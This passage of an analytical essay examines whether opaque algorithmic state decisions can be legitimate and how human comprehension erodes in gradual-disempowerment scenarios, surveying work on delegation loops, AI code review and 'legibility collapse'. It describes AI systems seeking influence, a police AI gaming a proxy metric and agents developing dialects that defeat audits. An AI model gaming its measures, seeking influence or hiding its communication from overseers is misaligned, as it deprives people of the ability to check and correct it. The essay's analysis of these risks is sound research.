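| How to refuse or appeal | The patient doesn't take it | Citizens vote for a different target | An official rechecks the claim with payslips |

A benefits agency could provide everything in the last column without being able to explain how its model works, though it would need independent checks on the model's error rate. The purpose could be harder to provide, because the agency knows what it trained the model to do, but the model may have learned something else, such as predicting which refusals will go unchallenged.

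Citizens can't refuse these systems as easily as patients can refuse a drug, so the comparison with medicine fails here. A patient who declines modafinil stays sleepy, but a claimant who declines the benefit may lose her home, and a voter can't opt out of inflation. Lazar raises the same problem for online platforms. He argues that users' agreement to the terms and conditions has little moral force because they have no reasonable alternative, and because the data they share also lets a platform draw conclusions about people who never agreed. Claimants therefore depend on a working appeal, and citizens on their ability to change the system together. If neither is available, explaining the system better wouldn't turn their use of it into consent.

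The argument at the start of this section can still work with a weaker third premise, which is that people have no reasons they can assess if they can't find out what a system is for, what is at stake, who is accountable for it and how to challenge it. People can find out these things about some opaque systems but not others.

### Governments that produce good results in secret

Some philosophers reject the argument's other premises. Instrumentalists, such as Richard Arneson, think political power is legitimate if it produces better results than the alternatives. On this view, those in power don't owe their subjects a justification, although giving one may improve the results.

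A hypothetical example shows how strong this position can be. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a benefit to which they are all entitled. A simple rule that everyone understands would wrongly refuse 5 percent of them (5,000 people), while an opaque model would wrongly refuse 2 percent (2,000 people). A ministry that chose the simple rule would have to tell 3,000 more people that they must go without the money so that their fellow citizens can understand the system.

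Defenders of public reason don't have to choose the simple rule, because the comparison between 2 and 5 percent is a reason that people can assess. But the ministry has to publish the comparison, let others check it, and show which people the model refuses. If most of the 2,000 were disabled, citizens might reasonably prefer the rule that makes more errors. They can't debate that choice if they know only that the ministry considers the results good.

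Brinkmann accepts that power has to meet moral standards, but denies that ordinary people must be able to tell whether it does. He imagines a talented student of colour who leaves an elite college after years of subtle discrimination. His tutors treat him more harshly than other students, but they, the dean and even the student come to believe that he lacked ability. If people can miss an injustice like this, they can also miss an extreme injustice across a whole society, as many people in past societies did. Extreme injustice makes a government illegitimate, so a government can be illegitimate without ordinary people being able to know it. Brinkmann adds that critics often use the idea of legitimacy to attack arrangements that most people can't imagine living without, which would be impossible if legitimacy depended on what those people could recognise.

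This is convincing against the view that legitimacy is always knowable. It also weakens a standard objection to instrumentalism, that people often can't tell which government produces the best results. But both of Brinkmann's arguments are about hidden illegitimacy, and they don't show that a government may conceal what it could reveal. Brinkmann himself opens with the example of Anthony, who is conscripted into a war that is just for reasons only top politicians and diplomats know, and calls it morally troubling to force him to fight.

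The arguments also weaken Lazar's position less than they first seem to. He requires citizens to be able to check whether their rulers follow proper procedures and have been authorised to rule, which is separate from whether the results are just. Some procedural unfairness can still escape notice, as it did at the college, but a duty to make checking possible can reduce this problem.

Defenders of delegation take a more moderate position, agreeing that somebody must be able to examine the system but accepting that it can be an expert body. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, concludes that only oversight bodies should have full transparency, at least for now, and that extending it to the general public is normally inadvisable. This fits with the views of Lazar, who would let representatives hear some explanations in private, and Vredenburgh,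 who wants experts to help people understand explanations. Citizens can delegate the inspection of a model, as they do with medicines, if they have reason to trust the inspectors, but they still need to know for themselves that the inspectors exist, what they look for and who can dismiss them.

The classic objection to rule by the well-informed comes from Bernard Williams. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had accepted that the best results might sometimes require an enlightened few to act on principles they kept from everyone else. Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. Even a governor who made good decisions would be managing people instead of treating them as capable of judging his rule. The philosopher Thomas Christiano similarly holds that just institutions must be able to show ordinary people that they are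 just.

An instrumentalist can answer that secret rule usually goes badly because nobody can catch the rulers' mistakes. That is true, but this objection would disappear if an AI system made secret rule reliably good. People who think secret rule would still be wrong in that case have to accept that citizens are entitled to know how they are governed, even if knowing makes them somewhat worse off. Many people accept this for themselves, for example when they want a doctor to tell them about an illness that nobody can treat.

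Williams's objection applies directly when a ministry knows what its model aims at and keeps this from the public. If the ministry can't tell either, nobody is ruling by a secret principle, but the ministry can offer no better justification than the organisation in Binns's example, which says only that a neural network produced the decision.

### Whether explanations make decisions seem legitimate

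Experiments can show whether people accept a decision more readily when it is explained. These experiments measure perceived legitimacy and can't show whether the decision-maker is entitled to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) warn in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance.

Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others has found that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions if an authority listens to them, seems neutral and explains itself. Most of this research concerned human authorities such as the police and courts. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested automated decisions in two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether the algorithm was open to outside inspection and whether the decision came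 with an explanation. Explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, but the effects weren't consistent across the scenarios.

In 2018, Binns and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether different styles of explanation changed people's views of how just automated decisions were, in matters such as loans and insurance. The style mattered mainly when the same person could compare several. When people saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation. Someone who receives a single letter from a benefits agency is in a similar position to the second group, with no other explanation to compare it with.

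People may also care who makes the decision. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge political decisions in the European Union made by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. People rated the process and results about as highly when politicians used AI as when they decided alone, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The experiment didn't test whether a good explanation would have changed their minds.

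Legal forms can increase acceptance too. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri discusses a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that people in China considered policies with a legal form more legitimate, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. This was true even of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as respect and a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. Abiri warns that organisations could exploit this with published rules and consultations that change nothing.

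An explanation can be effective even if it contains no reason. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues described an experiment in which someone asked people at a library's photocopier to let them go first. When the request was for five pages, 60 percent agreed without a reason, 94 percent agreed if the person said they were in a rush, and 93 percent agreed if the person said only that they had to make copies, which explains nothing. For twenty pages, 24 percent agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, compared with 42 percent for the real reason. People seem to pay more attention to reasons when more is at stake, which is mildly encouraging for decisions about welfare, but letting someone use a photocopier is very different from accepting a government's power.

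In Fuller's story, Rex's successor hands the government to psychiatrists and public relations experts so that people can be happy without rules. A ministry that judged its explanations only by how many claimants accepted them would also have a reason to placate people, because the letter that best calms a wrongly refused claimant also makes her least likely to appeal.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of legitimacy better by including decisions they know to be wrong. Suppose they show people 100 refusals, half of them mistaken, and people who get no explanation accept 50% of both the correct and the mistaken ones. If an explanation raises acceptance to 70% for both, it has made the agency look more legitimate without helping anyone judge it. If acceptance rises to 70% for the correct refusals and falls to 30% for the mistaken ones, the explanation has given people reasons they can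 assess.

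## Loss of comprehension in gradual disempowerment scenarios

Explanations and appeals help people only while someone with the power to change a system has a reason to listen. Writers on gradual disempowerment expect this reason to weaken as AI takes over people's work and judgement. They often add that people will stop understanding the systems they live under, but rarely say whether this would cause people's loss of influence, keep them from stopping it, or just accompany it.

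### When better measures stop helping

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI catastrophe probably won't begin with a malicious system suddenly seizing power. He observed that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But nobody can quickly check whether they have helped Bob figure out if Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, so whoever helps him has to understand why their advice should lead to a good outcome. Christiano expected machine learning to make measurable goals much easier to achieve, while progress on goals like Bob's would fall further behind.

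Societies often reward a measurable stand-in for what they want. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which victims report 800, and it trains the AI system that runs its police to reduce the number of reports. Reports fall to 400. There may now be only 500 burglaries, if victims still report at the same rate, or there may still be 1,000, with a reporting form so tedious that only 40 percent of victims complete it. The city can survey its residents to find out. But if it then rewards the system for good survey results, the system may make residents feel safer without reducing burglaries.

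Christiano thought people would keep up for a while by recognising such problems and improving the measures. Eventually this work would become too hard for human reasoning and would itself have to be done by trial and error, again aimed at something easy to measure. Comprehension matters in his scenario because people can repair a bad measure only as long as they can see how it fails. He didn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really would get richer for a while, and looking prosperous is one of the goals that the "incomprehensible system" would pursue.

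The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that try to expand their own influence. He argued that a society can suppress them only while it has some advantage over them in knowledge. If they become more sophisticated than people, the society needs AI to detect them, and that AI may start to seek influence too. He said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

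Institutions relied on bad measures long before AI, and the post says little about why they have served people reasonably well anyway.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that institutions have served people because they needed them. A customer can buy coffee even if nobody in the supply chain cares about her, because farmers, drivers and baristas work for money, and she has money to spend mainly because she does useful work herself. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

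Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them reasons to educate people and avoid provoking them too much. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Cultural beliefs that ruined the communities holding them also tended to disappear with those communities. This tendency to serve people because they are necessary is called implicit alignment. People also steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, but AI could weaken these methods too, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer if AI can do the work.

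Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to plot against humanity. Firms that keep people in charge may lose to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Nor can one institution easily compensate when another stops serving people. For example, if the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people depend on the state for their living, but the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and that humanity might not survive this.

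*Gradual Disempowerment* mentions comprehension in several places, but not in the six claims that make up its core argument. In its most extreme economic scenario, markets become too fast for people to take part in and too complex for them to regulate. In the equivalent scenario for the state, people can't follow the law without AI. In an earlier, milder scenario, where elections continue and public services look efficient, officials may already need more AI to check an AI's decisions.

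Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of whether people can understand it. They also suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate fields such as law and science on their own.

### Cause, failed brake or symptom

To see what lost comprehension contributes to disempowerment, suppose that everyone in a country drifting away from its people's interests suddenly understood its institutions completely and correctly.

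If the lack of understanding was a cause of the drift, the drift should now slow by itself. A ministry may have cut the wrong programmes for years because its well-meaning officials couldn't predict what the cuts would do. Once they can predict the effects, they will choose differently.

Loss of comprehension could also contribute to gradual disempowerment by removing a check on it. In that case, something else, such as competition between firms, drives the disempowerment and would continue to do so even if comprehension were restored. People could then see what was happening and try to stop it, but they would succeed only if they still had enough power.

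Finally, loss of comprehension could be a symptom of disempowerment. People may have stopped following the economy because they no longer work in it, much as most city dwellers know little about farming. Understanding the economy again wouldn't restore their jobs or bargaining power.

The core argument of Kulveit and colleagues would hold even if people understood everything, since the main cause of disempowerment they describe is AI replacing people's work. Most of what they write about comprehension is best read as describing the loss of a safeguard, because regulators and officials can't restrain markets or check decisions they don't understand. They say that gradual disempowerment may undermine the usual ways of correcting course and cause harms that people can't easily recognise in advance. Citizens may also lose track of the law because AI has taken over drafting it. This would be a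 symptom of disempowerment, but it would also remove a way for citizens to defend their interests.

Loss of comprehension can begin as a symptom of disempowerment and, over time, remove a check on it. Officials who no longer judge claims themselves, for example, lose the ability to tell when the AI is wrong.

### A loop from delegation to more delegation

Suppose an organisation hands some of its work to AI. Its staff get less practice, so they become worse at reviewing what the AI produces. Their review then takes time but catches few mistakes, which makes it sensible to delegate more work, including the review. Review may also become inadequate without any loss of skill, because AI may produce more than even skilled staff have time to check.

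| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Delegation reduces people's skill | Fairly good for people who are still learning, mixed for experienced doctors |
| Reduced skill weakens review | Indirect: programmers who learned a tool with AI did worst on questions about finding errors |
| More output weakens review | Direct but mixed, and almost all from software |
| Weaker review leads to more delegation | Little: some projects received more bot-written code after adopting an AI reviewer |

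No study seems to have followed one organisation through the whole loop, but Sahoo (2026) simulates it in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Policy myopia is governments' tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible risks. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make it worse. Each crisis diverts analysts and money from prevention, until the government no longer has people who could work on long-term problems. Officials also delegate more because human deliberation looks slow next to an AI's recommendation.

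Let $C_t$ be people's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations in year $t$, and $D_t$ the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. In the model,

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets $\delta$ to 0.08 and $\alpha$ to 0.09. If AI makes half of the decisions and people still use their capacity, it falls by 4 percent a year, and about 66 percent is left after ten years. If AI makes all of them and people never practise, it falls by 17 percent a year, and only about 16 percent is left. Delegation also increases as capacity falls, which closes the loop.

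In the simulations, the decline becomes irreversible after about 18 years. Formal channels for contesting decisions and similar measures delay this to about 25 years, and separately protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38. These figures deserve little weight. The equation has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can never rise, and a long decline is close to an assumption. Capacity does recover in the simulation with all of Sahoo's reforms, so that simulation must include something the equation leaves out. The estimates of how fast skills fade are also poorly supported. One source is a 2009 article called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", which doesn't seem to be evidence about how fast institutions lose expertise.

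The model still helps show what to measure. If organisations train people faster than delegation wears down their skills, the loop doesn't have to end in collapse.

### What happens to review when output doubles

Software is the easiest place to check whether review keeps up with AI, because code review usually leaves a record of who reviewed what. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others can read and comment on before someone merges it into the program.

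*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

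Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were. The people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

But the code didn't get measurably worse. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and it didn't undo a larger share of them or have to fix more of them afterwards. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that AI reviewers miss, the company would probably have had to undo or fix more pull requests. So these results count against the idea that less human review quickly leads to disaster.

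These figures aren't conclusive, though. A reviewer who approves 95 of 100 changes after reading them has the same merge rate as one who approves 95 without reading any. The company can undo only the faulty changes that someone notices, and problems with changes from the spring of 2026 had little time to appear. Even at a constant rate, twice as many changes also means twice as many faulty ones. Above all, the figures don't show whether anyone at the company still understands the program. A lack of understanding might not matter until the company needs a change that its AI tools can't make.

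The company was also a particularly favourable place to use AI, with no limits on engineers' use of the tools. He and colleagues therefore treat the effects as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects produce more code than before but get fewer human review comments per line. Accounts that run fleets of AI agents get especially few. Comments per line are a crude measure, though, since a long, repetitive file may not need many.

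Other studies found that people pay quite a lot of attention to AI's work. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of AI agents' pull requests that projects merge without review has been falling, and it is close to zero in the median project. Projects that do skip review seem to consider the risk, since they merged 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares five agents with human programmers. Pull requests from all five agents were merged faster on average, but those from four also received more comments.

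There is a little evidence for the last link in the loop. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers handled about 10 percent more pull requests, with about 14 percent more comments on each. Bots also submitted more pull requests, and larger ones. Automated review thus seems to have attracted more automated work without relieving maintainers. But this doesn't show that projects delegate more because their reviewers have become less skilled.

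The companies that build AI may be furthest along in this loss of comprehension. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. Each key aspect would need someone who understands it, but no one person would have to understand everything. A team that couldn't explain a piece would have to stop work on it until it could.

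Such an audit would interrupt the loop before weak review leads to more delegation. It would also show directly whether people understand the code, which merge rates can't. But a company that audits itself would be under pressure to set a low standard, which is one reason they want the auditors to be independent.

### The growing price of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* explains why organisations might review less even if their staff remain just as skilled. In its model, the cost of having AI do a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. The "measurability gap" is the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. According to the paper, leaving this gap unmanaged could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which output grows explosively but human agency declines.

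Suppose AI does a task for 8 euros and a person checks it for 4. A company with 1,200 euros can complete and check 100 tasks, or complete 150 without checking them. The price of the AI then falls to 1 euro per task, while checking still costs 4. Now the company can complete and check 240 tasks, or complete 1,200 unchecked. Checking used to reduce the company's output by a third and now reduces it by four fifths, although the people who check are as good as before and charge the same.

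But the company doesn't have to check everything. If it only wants to estimate how many tasks are wrong, it can check a random sample of 100 for 400 euros, whether it completes 240 tasks or a million. Software tests can also check many results at almost no cost, and AI may help people check the rest. So the gap is most worrying where a single mistake can be disastrous, or where people need years of experience to recognise one. In the model, human verification is the bottleneck, so how far the gap widens depends on how much of the checking machines can safely do.

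### Agents with their own conventions

Review also gets harder if people can no longer read what they are supposed to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, calls this "legibility collapse". It can happen when AI agents develop a shorthand for working together, even if they aren't hiding anything. If the shorthand works, it can spread as other agents adopt it, and on the open internet nobody is responsible for keeping agents' messages readable. Audits may become useless without anyone noticing, since the agents still do their work.

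An organisation could require its agents to attach a readable justification whenever they hand work to each other, but the justification may not match the agent's actual reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends industry-wide conventions for how agents explain their actions to users and to each other. Such conventions would at least make someone responsible for keeping the messages readable.

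So far, legibility collapse is mostly a prediction. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) claims that it occurred in closed groups of AI agents, which developed efficient dialects that only machines use. In other cases, though, the agents' conversations broke down into repetitive noise. An agent that answers every message with the same irrelevant text is hard to understand, but not because it has found a better way to coordinate. The observations are also weak evidence about agents that do useful work for a company, because the company would soon notice if its agents produced noise.

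### Would people just let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Kulveit and colleagues, he says, include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that would hold it back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly for rules on AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance, especially since many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, so disempowerment wouldn't happen everywhere in the same way.

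He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops. This could happen before any such AI exists.

This is a good objection to the idea that disempowerment would be smooth, but a weaker one to the idea that it could happen. The machine breakers mostly lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that people could lose control permanently, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance briefly, and suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government.

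People can also sometimes slow a change by resisting it, even if they understand little about it. A weaver who knew that the new looms threatened his wages didn't need a theory of industrialisation to smash one. But knowing that something is wrong isn't enough to know what to demand. Christiano expected that popular movements for reform would arise but would mostly be badly directed, because people would have only a vague sense of what had gone wrong. For example, an angry public might force the government to ban a harmless chatbot but leave in place the systems that set people's taxes.

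People who trust existing institutions answer instead that the state will regulate the market and voters will control the state. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one institution's influence on another can be used for or against people. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to shape policy and public opinion. In a follow-up post, Kulveit compared always relying on some other institution to a shell game.

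One can also doubt that societies serve people well enough for the argument to apply. Slave economies depended heavily on the labour of enslaved people and treated them terribly. Being needed evidently doesn't ensure good treatment for people who can't refuse to work or leave. Kulveit and colleagues say they don't claim that societal systems are just or fully satisfy people's preferences. Their argument requires only that things could get much worse if these systems stopped depending on people. Slavery is consistent with this weaker claim, since even slave owners had a reason to keep their workers alive.

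Evidence from people who aren't needed economically is more encouraging. Pensioners in rich democracies produce little for the market, but governments pay them a good deal because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Norway earns a lot from oil and has remained a democracy. These cases suggest people can keep influence without being needed as workers. But pensioners live among workers who are needed, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone were needed.

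### Two countries

Suppose in one country AI drafts and applies the tax and benefit laws, and no lawyer can understand them, but most tax revenue still comes from wages, and people still run the hospitals, power plants and police. In another country, the laws fit on ten pages that any adult can understand, but automated companies pay nearly all the taxes, and machines do nearly all the work, including policing.

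Both countries cut a benefit from 400 a month to 100. In the country with the opaque laws, claimants can't find out why, and may not know that everyone's benefit was cut. But some of them emigrate or become too ill to work, and tax revenue falls. Nurses and police officers have relatives who lost money, and some go on strike. The government therefore has a strong reason to restore the old benefit, which it can do without finding out what went wrong. This pressure on the government is a rough and slow form of protection, and it wouldn't correct a mistake in a pension formula that nobody notices for thirty years.

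Suppose a country has clear laws, but its government no longer depends on citizens for taxes or labor. Every claimant can work out exactly what she has lost and who decided it, but the government loses no revenue or staff by ignoring her. She can still vote, but the government could postpone the election or ignore the result without risking a strike or a mutiny. Australia's Robodebt scheme was also easy to understand, and it took years to stop even though the country still needed its citizens.

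If the premises of Kulveit and colleagues are right, the country with clear laws is therefore in more danger. But the complexity of legislation, a measure they propose, would rank that country as safer. A government could simplify its laws while replacing its workers and taxpayers with machines, and by this measure it would look safer every year. Researchers would have to combine the measure with others that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as labour's share of GDP.

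Someone who trusts elections and courts more than they do could reasonably prefer the clear laws. If voters keep their power even when nobody needs their work, they can use it much better when they know what the government is doing. The disagreement is then about how long a government that doesn't need its people will keep obeying them, which people can't tell from reading the law.

Understanding is probably most useful before people stop being needed, while they can still use their bargaining power to protect themselves. The people in the opaque country have that power, but they might not notice it declining. If wages supplied 80 percent of tax revenue ten years ago and supply 50 percent now, publishing that share every year would be enough to warn them, even if they didn't understand the tax laws.
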